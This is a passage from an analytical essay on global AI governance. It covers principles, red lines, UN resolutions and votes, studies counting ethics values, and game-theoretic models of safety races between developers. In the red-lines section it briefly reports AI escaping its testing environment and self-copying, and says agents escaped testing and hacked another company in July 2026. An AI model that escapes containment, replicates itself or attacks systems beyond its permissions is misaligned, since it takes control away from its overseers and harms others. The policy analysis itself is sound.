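The numbers and the systems are both hypothetical, but someone has to choose actual numbers. Inspectors would also have to repeat the tests. Chatham House, a think tank in London, warns that a dataset without evident bias can become unrepresentative as the population changes, which makes it hard to draw a measurable and enforceable line.

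Mittelstadt's objection is therefore right about principles on their own, except in blatant cases. If the triage tool sent patients home with no human involved, both inspectors would fail the hospital without further rules. The details also differ too much between the two systems for a worldwide text to sensibly contain them, so health and media regulators would have to write them. The international principle would give those regulators a reason to start.

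Precise principles are also harder to get states to sign. After the 2023 text on military AI, the United States endorsed a "blueprint for action" in 2024, but China did not. This year's declaration proposed more concrete principles, which made some countries uneasy, and neither power signed it, according to Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. The change of government in Washington probably explains some of this, but the pattern is what one would expect if states sign most readily when they can interpret a text as they like.

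### Different values, cheap signatures

Critics say that universal principles either hide disagreements about values or let powerful states impose their own. Inspectors could agree that humans oversee a moderation system and still disagree about what it should remove, because one country may protect as satire what another treats as a crime. In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) give the example of fairness in AI, which all G20 members support. In their account, the EU applies it by banning facial recognition, while China, in the name of social stability, permits systems that recognise people's ethnicity. The EU's AI Act in fact bans only some uses of facial recognition, but the two approaches still differ sharply.

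One reply is that countries don't need identical rules. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes making different regulatory systems work together while preserving national sovereignty. For instance, a company might test a model once, and several countries might accept the results while setting their own limits. Another reply is Metzinger's suggestion to start from the disasters everyone dreads.

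These replies work fairly well for weapons and testing methods, but accepting them means giving up much of the human rights argument, because a standard flexible enough to allow AI that identifies people's ethnicity would not protect a persecuted minority.

Governments can also sign a non-binding text without changing their policies. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI". The next day the United States was among 86 countries that endorsed the summit's declaration on secure and trustworthy AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The declaration contained no concrete commitments, so the United States could endorse it without abandoning Kratsios's position.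 Roberts and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the states that adopted UNESCO's recommendation had worked with UNESCO on its policy tools, and that the others faced no repercussions.

A more serious charge is that declarations replace regulation, because a minister or company can point to one when someone demands a law. Voluntary bodies face the same suspicion. In 2020 the digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, which technology companies helped found, because it concluded that the partnership had failed to influence its member companies.

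The charge is hard to prove, since nobody knows what a government would have done without the declaration. France and Germany endorsed both the OECD's and UNESCO's principles and still helped to pass the AI Act. Signing a declaration takes little effort, but it can also cause trouble for a government later, when journalists, courts or opposition parties quote the text back at it. That is a reason to write principles specific enough that a breach can be identified.

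### Binding the states that matter

Thierer expects binding rules to fail too, because the states that matter would refuse to join or would cheat. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and immediately began a huge secret programme to develop them. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and India, refused to sign the 1997 treaty against landmines. A state that obeyed a treaty while an adversary broke it could be in more danger than if there were no treaty.

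The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for international prohibitions on AI, cite the same landmine treaty as a success, because smaller states and civil society produced binding law without the great powers. Both sides have their facts right, but landmines are a poor guide to an AI race. A country that clears its own mines protects its own farmers whatever other countries do, whereas being careful with frontier AI protects a country much less if its rival is careless.

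Biological weapons are a closer comparison, and the treaty banning them had no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors who have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, though a state can still hide undeclared ones. For AI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets the demanding target of making cheating vastly harder through checks and enforcement, for example by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long. A one-month run would then take more than eight years.

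Governments would still have to accept such checks, but narrow commitments seem possible even where broad ones aren't. The Trump administration opposes working with international bodies on AI frameworks but still talks with allies about specific security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). In 2024, the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

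Thierer thinks a global AI regulator would be unworkable and also unwise, because sweeping restrictions on a dual-use technology would hold back robots for health care along with killer robots. Roberts and colleagues want more cooperation but doubt that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would work, because AI doesn't depend on scarce materials the way nuclear weapons do. They also think it would be at greater risk of capture than the IAEA, with the companies it regulates coming to steer it because they have so much money at stake.

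Companies also know their own models best, so any such agency would need their help. At the Security Council meeting in September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for common standards for testing frontier models. Their advice may be good, but companies that help write a test can make it suit them.

These objections are much stronger against an agency with broad powers than against principles that national authorities enforce. The organisers of the Global Call suggest that national governments license advanced systems and punish breaches, while an international body develops auditing methods and verifies compliance. Companies could still try to capture that body, but they would gain less from doing so.

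The strongest objection to universality is that a small group of powers could do more. Roberts and colleagues observe that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to mitigate the key risks, because so few places can develop and regulate AI. Three parties can negotiate details, inspect one another and retaliate. Adding 190 countries without frontier laboratories would mostly slow them down.

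A small club of countries is better suited than universal rules to restraining a race between frontier laboratories, but it is weaker on the other problems. Countries outside the club would still suffer the misdiagnoses and intrusions, and they might ignore rules they had no part in writing. The club may also not keep control for long, since models that anyone can download are only some months behind the leading ones. Rival clubs can form too. In July 2026, China launched an AI governance body in Shanghai with 29 founding nations (Caixin Global, 2026). If American allies and Chinese partners each write their own standards, countries can easily come to treat a disagreement about safety as a test of loyalty.

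### Principles, red lines or a framework convention

The best-known proposal for prohibitions is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which three research organisations launched at the UN on 22 September 2025. Its *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) called for an international agreement on "do-not-cross" limits, backed by enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed the call. By early December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement. In late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked them for a global framework on AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

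The organisers define red lines as specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Their examples include uses such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons and behaviours such as an AI copying itself without human authorisation. They don't endorse any particular list, and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The distinction between behaviours and uses matters for enforcement. Authorities can test a model for a dangerous capability before release, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out, but they can punish misuse only after it happens.

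Red lines are less precise than they look. One example bans weapons that kill without "meaningful human control", which raises the same questions the inspectors had about the nurse. Türk offered a clearer line when he said that AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment. OpenAI's agents did that in July 2026 and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, which would clearly have breached such a rule. But under the organisers' plan, national governments would impose the penalties, so the US government would have had to punish an American company under a treaty it doesn't want.

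A list limited to what everyone accepts may also leave out things that some governments do. Participants in the campaign's workshops converged on six areas: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Mass surveillance is not among them, although the organisers include it in their examples.

Under a framework convention, states first accept general duties and agree to keep meeting, then negotiate protocols with specific limits, which each state can join or refuse. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, with a 1985 convention that required little, followed by the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which began phasing out the chemicals that deplete ozone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar path for AI, from transparency measures to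 a full agreement that restricts frontier development. It warns that countries outside the agreement, or secret projects within member countries, could still make it fail.

| | Broad principles | Red lines | Framework convention with protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Nobody in particular; each signature stands alone | Every state whose developers could cross the line | Any willing group at first; later, the states that matter for each protocol |
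| What anyone checks | At most, states' reports on their own progress | Capabilities before release, uses afterwards | Reports at first, then whatever a protocol specifies |
| What happens on breach | Embarrassment | National penalties, where states have enacted them | Discussion at first; a protocol can add penalties |

Broad principles do the least to restrain an AI race because they give governments no way to check on their rivals. A narrow red line on a testable capability would do the most, if the few states with frontier laboratories accepted it. A framework convention suits a technology whose dangers nobody can list in advance, but it is slow, and until states add protocols it provides only general principles and regular meetings.

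Governments could combine the designs. In a proposal to the Security Council, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for verifying commitments and common standards for testing models. Most countries could sign the ban without giving up much, while those with frontier laboratories would have to accept most of the checks.

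How much any of this would achieve is an empirical question. Broad principles will achieve little if states routinely ignore what they sign. If competition doesn't make laboratories careless, the main reason for binding rivals to the same rules disappears, though the cross-border harms remain. The small club can work only if the United States and China make deals and keep them. A rule that humans must control weapons will protect few people if soldiers in war have only seconds to approve each target.

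## How far states agree: the texts, votes and institutions

Supporters of universal principles often start from the claim that countries already agree on the basics. Researchers have tested this by counting the values that appear in documents on AI. Votes provide a different test, because a government has to decide whether it can accept one particular text.

### Counting values

The best-known count is by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*. They found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, the same number that Mittelstadt gave, and 88% of these had appeared after 2016. They coded the documents by grouping related words under eleven headings and recording which headings each document touched on.

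| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | Some of the words counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Equality, non-discrimination, redress, access |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | Accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | Personal or private information |
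| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | Well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Consent, choice, liberty |
| Trust | 28 | Trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | Environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | Dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | Social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but the five most common each appeared in more than half. Jobin and colleagues concluded that global agreement was emerging on those five, but with substantial disagreement about what they mean, why they matter and how to apply them.

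Organisations disagreed widely about what transparency, the most popular principle, requires. Some wanted developers to disclose their source code, while others wanted them to disclose how they use data, what a system's limitations are, or how much money has gone into it. Data protection offices and non-profit groups were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. A regulator who wants to audit a company and a company that would rather publish a software tool explaining its model's decisions therefore both count as supporting transparency, even though the company may have proposed the tool to avoid audits.

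The sample also provides little evidence about states. Companies wrote 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. Organisations in the United States and the United Kingdom issued 40% of the total, while China and the countries of Africa and South America issued none. Some organisations appear more than once, since the list includes three reports by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, and two versions of the same document by an engineers' association. *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024) describes a later review, Worldwide AI Ethics, which covered 200 documents from more parts of the world.

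Even with a bigger sample, the results depend on how the principles are coded. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022), which compares principles by continent, lists accountability among the OECD's five principles and finds that privacy and responsibility are missing. Under the 2019 coding, accountability would have counted as responsibility. The OECD's text also includes privacy, but under the principle on human-centred values, so a researcher who reads only the headings will miss it. Both ways of counting are defensible. The figures are therefore a decent guide to which values are popular, but they don't reliably measure how much anyone agrees.

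A more recent comparison, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026), covers only governments. Faveri and Bhasin searched for national AI strategies in 205 countries, including some outside the UN. By the end of 2025, 95 countries had published one, 30 were working on one, and five governments had called for one. Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 of the published strategies, separating the goals each government sets, the means it chooses and the principles it says it will respect. They took their categories from the strategies and coded for underlying meaning as well as particular words.

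Of the 74 strategies, 71 include support for national AI research and 68 include ethical use of AI. The governments differ much more over whether to make protecting human rights a goal, involve the public in decisions, or include principles such as diversity and inclusion. Faveri and Bhasin see a gap between general commitments and the choices that would put them into practice, and warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language but do little to act on it.

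They also found strong convergence on economic competitiveness, but this is agreement only in the statistical sense. If seventy governments each resolve to get ahead of the others, their strategies will look very similar, and that similarity is a reason to expect a race.

Faveri and Bhasin also compared countries with their regional strategies. African countries followed the African Union's strategy most closely. EU members matched the EU's strategy on regulation and the economy but diverged from it on human-centred values. They diverged even though they share a parliament, a court and the AI Act, none of which supports a worldwide text.

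### What the widely accepted texts ask

The OECD's 2019 principles have been in place the longest. They call for inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. China has not formally committed to them, but it accepted much the same content through the G20.

UNESCO's 2021 recommendation has far more supporters and is, in places, much stricter. All 193 states that then belonged to UNESCO adopted it. The United States had left at the end of 2018; it rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. Much of the recommendation is general, but it includes a plain instruction not to use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance. China adopted it, yet Roberts and colleagues describe the country as permitting systems that recognise people's ethnicity. Chinese officials may not regard these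 systems as mass surveillance, or may not feel bound by the instruction, and UNESCO has no procedure that would force them to say which.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored the text, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. The Assembly affirmed that people have the same rights online as offline. It also called on states and others to stop using any AI system that could not be run without breaking human rights law, or that creates "undue risks" to people's rights, as Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reported.

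"Refrain from or cease" is strong language for the UN, but the first test attached to it is lenient, because a government can argue that almost any system, including one that identifies faces at a demonstration, could operate lawfully with the right safeguards. Under the second test, each state decides for itself what counts as "undue". The resolution also leaves out military AI.

The Assembly adopted this resolution by consensus, and did the same in July 2024 with a Chinese-led one on closing the gap in access to AI. Consensus means that no state asked for a vote. A government that dislikes a text can stay quiet to avoid a quarrel, so consensus is weaker evidence of support than co-sponsorship. The first resolution's 123 co-sponsors made up almost two thirds of the membership and included both leading AI powers.

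The New Delhi summit declaration of February 2026 is the least demanding of the four. The United States endorsed it a day after its delegate rejected global governance of AI.

| Text | Main request | Who joined | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | Fair, explainable and safe AI, with someone accountable for it | 47 adherents; China only through the G20's version | The OECD catalogues and compares national policies |
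| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | Ethical rules in many policy areas; no social scoring or mass surveillance | All 193 members at the time, without the United States | Policy tools, which fewer than a quarter of states had worked on with UNESCO |
| General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | Stop using systems that cannot respect human rights | Consensus, with 123 co-sponsors | Further debates and resolutions |
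| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Secure and trustworthy AI | 86 countries, including the United States | No concrete commitments to follow up |

None of the four carries a penalty for breach. They also don't limit what a frontier laboratory may train, so a government could comply with all of them and still develop AI as fast as it liked.

### The panel, the dialogue and the organisation in Shanghai

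AI has moved up the diplomatic agenda. In the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke raised it, up from five in the debate four years earlier. More delegations raised AI than climate change or human rights. These figures come from the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). They measure attention rather than agreement, since governments may raise a subject because they disagree about it.

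The UN has responded mainly by creating forums for discussion. In September 2024 the General Assembly decided to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to its *Mandato y modalidades para el establecimiento y funcionamiento del Panel Científico Internacional* (2025). The Assembly took almost another year to settle how they would work. The panel is meant to give all countries the same evidence and the dialogue is meant to let them all express their views, but neither can require states or companies to act.

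Even so, the United States objected strongly when the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Only Paraguay joined it in voting no, the Associated Press reported in *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). Almost every government accepted the panel, but the one that opposed it most strongly is home to the three companies with the leading public models. Without American help, the panel's scientists can still read published research, but they will find it much harder to learn what those companies keep private.

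The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. It will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis as one of its two chairs, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Two days a year leave little time for negotiation. The co-chairs wrote a summary of the first meeting, so governments did not have to agree on its wording, but none of them has endorsed it.

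China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and launched it in Shanghai a year later, with 29 founding nations, according to Caixin Global. Joining an organisation is usually a bigger step than endorsing a declaration, because members may have to contribute money and staff. But 29 is a small share of the world's countries, and those that joined have not left the UN's panel or dialogue. Some may simply want Chinese technology and training. Membership therefore doesn't show that a state accepts a Chinese view of how to govern AI, just as signing the New Delhi declaration doesn't show that the 86 signatories accept an American or Indian one.

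António Guterres wants the UN's two bodies to lead to something firmer, and his call for a global framework on AI risks within a year became public on 24 November 2026. He told the Security Council that day that governments should agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He also wanted credible, independent oversight, as Xinhua reported. These proposals go well beyond the four texts, since a baseline for frontier systems would apply to the models themselves. A secretary-general can only ask governments to act, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue a deadline that falls almost eleven months later.

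### Seventy-nine to fifty-seven

At almost the same moment, the UN's Second Committee split over a Russian draft resolution on AI governance, approving it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Every UN member can vote in the committee, which deals with economic and financial questions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) takes these figures from the UN press release of 25 November, whose title mentions "Divisions over AI Governance".

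Two Russian reports, РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) and Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), give a slightly different count of 42 abstentions, which doesn't affect the outcome. Коммерсантъ published its story when it was still the evening of 24 November in New York, so the delegates must have voted by then.

The draft's stated purpose was to take stock of the first year of the panel and the dialogue, and to confirm that member states support them. It was not a list of AI principles. Its 13 points affirmed the UN's central role in discussing AI for development, excluding military uses, and stressed technology transfer, digital sovereignty, cultural and linguistic diversity, and the gap between rich and poor countries. It also contained a clause on respecting human rights throughout an AI system's life, according to Коммерсантъ,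 which lists the co-sponsors as Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua.

Most of the objections that EconoTimes reports concerned procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said the vote proved that the text lacked consensus. The United States objected to the substance, saying that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. This probably referred to open-source software, since Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, acknowledged that other states had accused the drafters of paying it too much attention.

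Chumakov said Russia had also been accused of creating parallel negotiations and of quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the dialogue. He said his delegation had removed the most troublesome passages. According to РАПСИ, he said some states voted no because they didn't want the text to prioritize helping developing countries or to express concern that a few companies and states hold the technology.

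It is hard to tell from outside whether a procedural objection is sincere, but the dispute over the summary was about substance as well as procedure. A summary by two co-chairs commits nobody, but a resolution that quotes parts of it gives those parts the Assembly's authority. Whoever picks the quotations therefore has some control over what the dialogue appears to have decided. Chumakov also has a point, because the Assembly created the two bodies partly to promote sustainable development and bridge digital divides, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

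Russia's sponsorship must have mattered too. Many of the governments that voted no have supported Ukraine against Russia for almost five years and were reluctant to give Moscow a diplomatic success. Other votes at the same committee meeting also had little to do with the subject of the text. The United States, for example, opposed a text on sand and dust storms because it referred to meetings hosted in Tehran.

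Still, that text passed by 179 votes to three, and one on trade and development passed by 134 to three. By comparison, 57 votes against is a lot. The 79 states in favour were 58% of those that voted for or against, but only about 41% of the UN's members.

The February vote suggests that the agreement of 2024 has not collapsed. Only two countries voted against the panel's members then, so at least 55 of the 57 that opposed Russia's draft in November had not voted against the panel nine months earlier, and they were probably not rejecting it now. None of the reported objections is to the clause on human rights.

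The vote weakens the idea that states that agree on values will also agree on institutions. The majority shrank to 79 once a text addressed who steers the UN's work, who shares technology and who pays. Some states abstained for practical reasons. Zambia did so because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next dialogue. Mexico voted yes but asked everyone to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Neither position fits a division into two hostile blocs. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

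### Whether anyone acted

All of this is evidence of what governments will accept in public. It is much harder to find out whether they behave differently afterwards. Even Faveri and Bhasin only compare documents with each other, and a ministry can publish an excellent strategy and never act on it.

Roberts and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of states had worked with UNESCO on its policy tools. This discouraging finding comes closer to measuring what states do, but it is an imperfect measure. A country may protect its citizens well without UNESCO's help, or complete every questionnaire without acting on the answers.

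The principles' influence is clearest in later texts. The EU's AI Act, which is binding on companies, borrows the OECD's definition of an AI system, so a voluntary text has helped to settle which systems the law covers. This effect is limited, because the EU would very probably have regulated AI anyway, using its own definition.

A proper test of an agreement's effect would compare countries that signed with similar countries that didn't. The broader the agreement, the harder this becomes. Hardly any state stayed out of UNESCO's recommendation, so there are almost no countries to compare the signatories with. The OECD's principles do have outsiders, but the adherents are mostly rich democracies with working regulators, and they would probably have better rules than the outsiders even without the principles.

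Researchers could learn more by tracking one specific promise in the March 2024 resolution, which calls on governments to stop using certain systems. They could list the face recognition and welfare fraud systems that public authorities were running that month, find out which ones the authorities have since shut down, and ask the officials responsible why. If most cite a domestic court case or scandal, the resolution probably made little difference. If some can show that they reviewed their systems because of the resolution, that would be better evidence of its effect than a larger number of co-sponsors.

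## What mathematical models of AI races predict

To study whether developers in a race would neglect safety, economists and political scientists have written down what each competitor wants and knows, then calculated what it would choose. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice.

### Capability minus safety

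*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

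A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities run from 0 to µ, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a lot if µ is 0.5 and little if µ is 10. A team without rivals would take every precaution (s = 1), so all the risk in the model comes from competition.

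The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. For example, a laboratory may know its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the cut gains the team εse/µ. But the cut also makes its AI more likely to fail in the cases where it would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals this loss at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

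Now suppose that each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', and that every team sets its safety at the same fraction k of its capability. A team then wins if all its rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)<sup>n−1</sup>. Its score is (1 − k)x, so cutting safety by ε raises its chance of winning by ε(n − 1)x<sup>n−2</sup>/((1 − k)µ<sup>n−1</sup>). The expected gain is this increase times the value of winning, kxe. It equals the expected loss from lower safety, ε(x/µ)<sup>n−1</sup>, when ke(n − 1) = 1 − k. Safety is therefore x/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1. Weak teams cut safety the most because they will probably lose anyway, so they lose little by making their own AI less safe.

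If all teams have full information, only the top two matter. When the leader is ahead by ∆ in capability and chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by setting its own safety below s − ∆, which gives it an expected payoff slightly less than s − ∆. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It gives up when s is no higher than ∆/e, so the leader sets s to ∆/e, or to 1 if ∆ is larger than e.

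With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, both teams are completely safe if they have no information, because µ equals en. With private information, safety is half of capability. The stronger team has an average capability of 4/3, so average safety is 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33%. With public information, safety equals the lead, which averages 2/3, but a lead above 1 adds no safety, so average safety is 7/12 and the risk is 42%.

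| Risk of disaster when µ = 2 | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, lowering enmity never raises the risk. Adding teams usually does, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At enmity 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is about 4.0% with five teams, compared with 4.7% with two.

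### Why knowing more raises the risk

If two strong teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8, again with e = 1 and µ = 2, and each knows only its own, the stronger one expects to win, sets its safety at 0.95 and runs a 5% risk. If both know the gap is only 0.1, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.1 to stay ahead, and the risk is 90%.

With capabilities of 1.0 and 0.1, public information lowers the leader's risk from 50% to 10%, because the leader knows how weak its rival is. Knowing about rivals therefore lowers the risk in lopsided races and raises it in close ones, and the close ones count for more in the average here. The difference in average risk between public and private information widens as µ grows. Under private information, the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely, while under public information it is enough for the two leading teams to be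 close.

Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that true information does harm by becoming known. The hazard doesn't always arise, even in their model. At e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, two teams face a 67% risk when information is public and 78% when it is private. But if the hazard is real for frontier AI, the greater disclosure that nearly everyone who drafts principles wants from laboratories could increase the risk.

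The result depends on several strong assumptions. The model has one winner, and only the winner's AI can do damage. Safety always slows a team down, and customers' trust never helps a safer team win. The number of teams is fixed, no regulator exists, and each team chooses its level of safety only once. Readers on the forum LessWrong raised some of these problems in a discussion headed *AI arms race*. One pointed out that a laboratory might become much more careful once its leaders believed their work was dangerous. Another noted that companies also profit from having the best AI along the way, which matters a good deal now that they sell each generation of models.

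### Luck, and rivals who lag

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this structure but makes the winner depend partly on chance. In its model of two states, a parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 in score gives a 52% chance of winning when m = 1 and an 88% chance when m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model, in which the leader always wins.

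When a small lead adds little to a state's chance of winning, the state has little reason to cut corners on safety to get one. As the decisiveness parameter m approaches zero, both states choose complete safety. In the main example, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 wins roughly 65% of the time. Below that level, disclosure makes the race safer. The information hazard therefore exists only if small leads are decisive, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

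Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show the danger of secrecy. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case fits the model only loosely, because building more missiles is different from building less safe ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose their historical cases to illustrate the mechanism, so the cases don't test it.

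The size of the gap between rivals also matters. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), states learn about a technology over time and decide whether to deploy it before they know how to make it safe. A laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile, holds back from deploying risky technology until it catches up. A capable and very hostile laggard deploys it anyway, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. This second result is nearly the reverse of the one in the 2013 model with public information, in which close races are the most dangerous.

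Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a state uses an old drone with a 5% risk of disaster because a newer, better one has a 20% risk. Engineers cut the newer drone's risk to 12%, the state switches to it, and the risk more than doubles. If the engineers had cut the newer drone's risk below 5%, their work would have reduced the risk. The effect disappears if the state was already using the newer drone.

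*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human participants who lagged were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that participants responded to what their opponent had just done. This is some evidence for models in which rivals react to each other, but participants in an idealised game are a weak guide to governments, which have far more to lose and far more time to think.

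Leaders can also give laggards an incentive to hold back. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares some technical discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. No one has to enforce the bargain because each side gains by keeping it.

### When restraint can hold

Whether two competitors can both stay careful depends on whether each would stay careful if the other did. The two invented firms competing for a contract worth 100 can each expect more by hurrying their tests, whatever the other does. Hurrying raises a firm's expected payoff from 49 to 90 if its rival is careful, and from nothing to 45 if its rival also hurries.

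Suppose a court makes a firm pay damages of 600 for any disaster it causes, which happens in 2% of cases after full testing and 10% after hurried testing. If its rival is careful, a firm's expected payoff is 43 from testing fully and 30 from hurrying, so it tests fully. If its rival hurries, the firm does better by hurrying too, with an expected payoff of 15 rather than zero. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one where both firms test fully and one where both hurry, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With damages above 900, each firm would test fully whatever its rival did. With damages below about 456, both would hurry again.

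*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that favour cooperation, all of which appear in the example. They are high trust, a large gain if all developers are careful (shared upside), a large loss if all are careless (shared downside), a small loss from being careful alone (low exposure) and a small gain from being careless alone (low advantage). In the example, damages of 600 reduce the advantage of hurrying alone from a gain of 41 to a loss of 13. The paper gives no formulas for how much trust is enough. Among other practical steps, it suggests correcting developers who overestimate how much their interests conflict.

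*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds much the same pattern for two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. It assumes racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Both states pause if each cares enough about that risk, and both race if they care too little, especially when they are nearly level. With moderate concern, they may pause if they trust each other. In another case, the leader pauses while the laggard races to try to overtake it.

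Unsurprisingly, states pause in a model where a catastrophe would harm them enough, but it is uncertain whether leaders see catastrophe that way. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls and open letters as signs that the perceived harm is growing, but these mostly record the views of people who don't decide whether to race.

Two models from 2026 let firms watch and respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. If the disaster rate from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, a safe pace is stable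 and all-out racing isn't. Between these cutoffs, both are stable. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 disaster per unit of time.

Moderately dangerous AI may therefore produce a worse race than very dangerous AI, because firms that fear disaster enough will slow down on their own. Faster safety research also favours restraint, since it lowers both cutoffs. But firms in this model care only about their own profits, so they respond only to dangers that threaten the firm itself.

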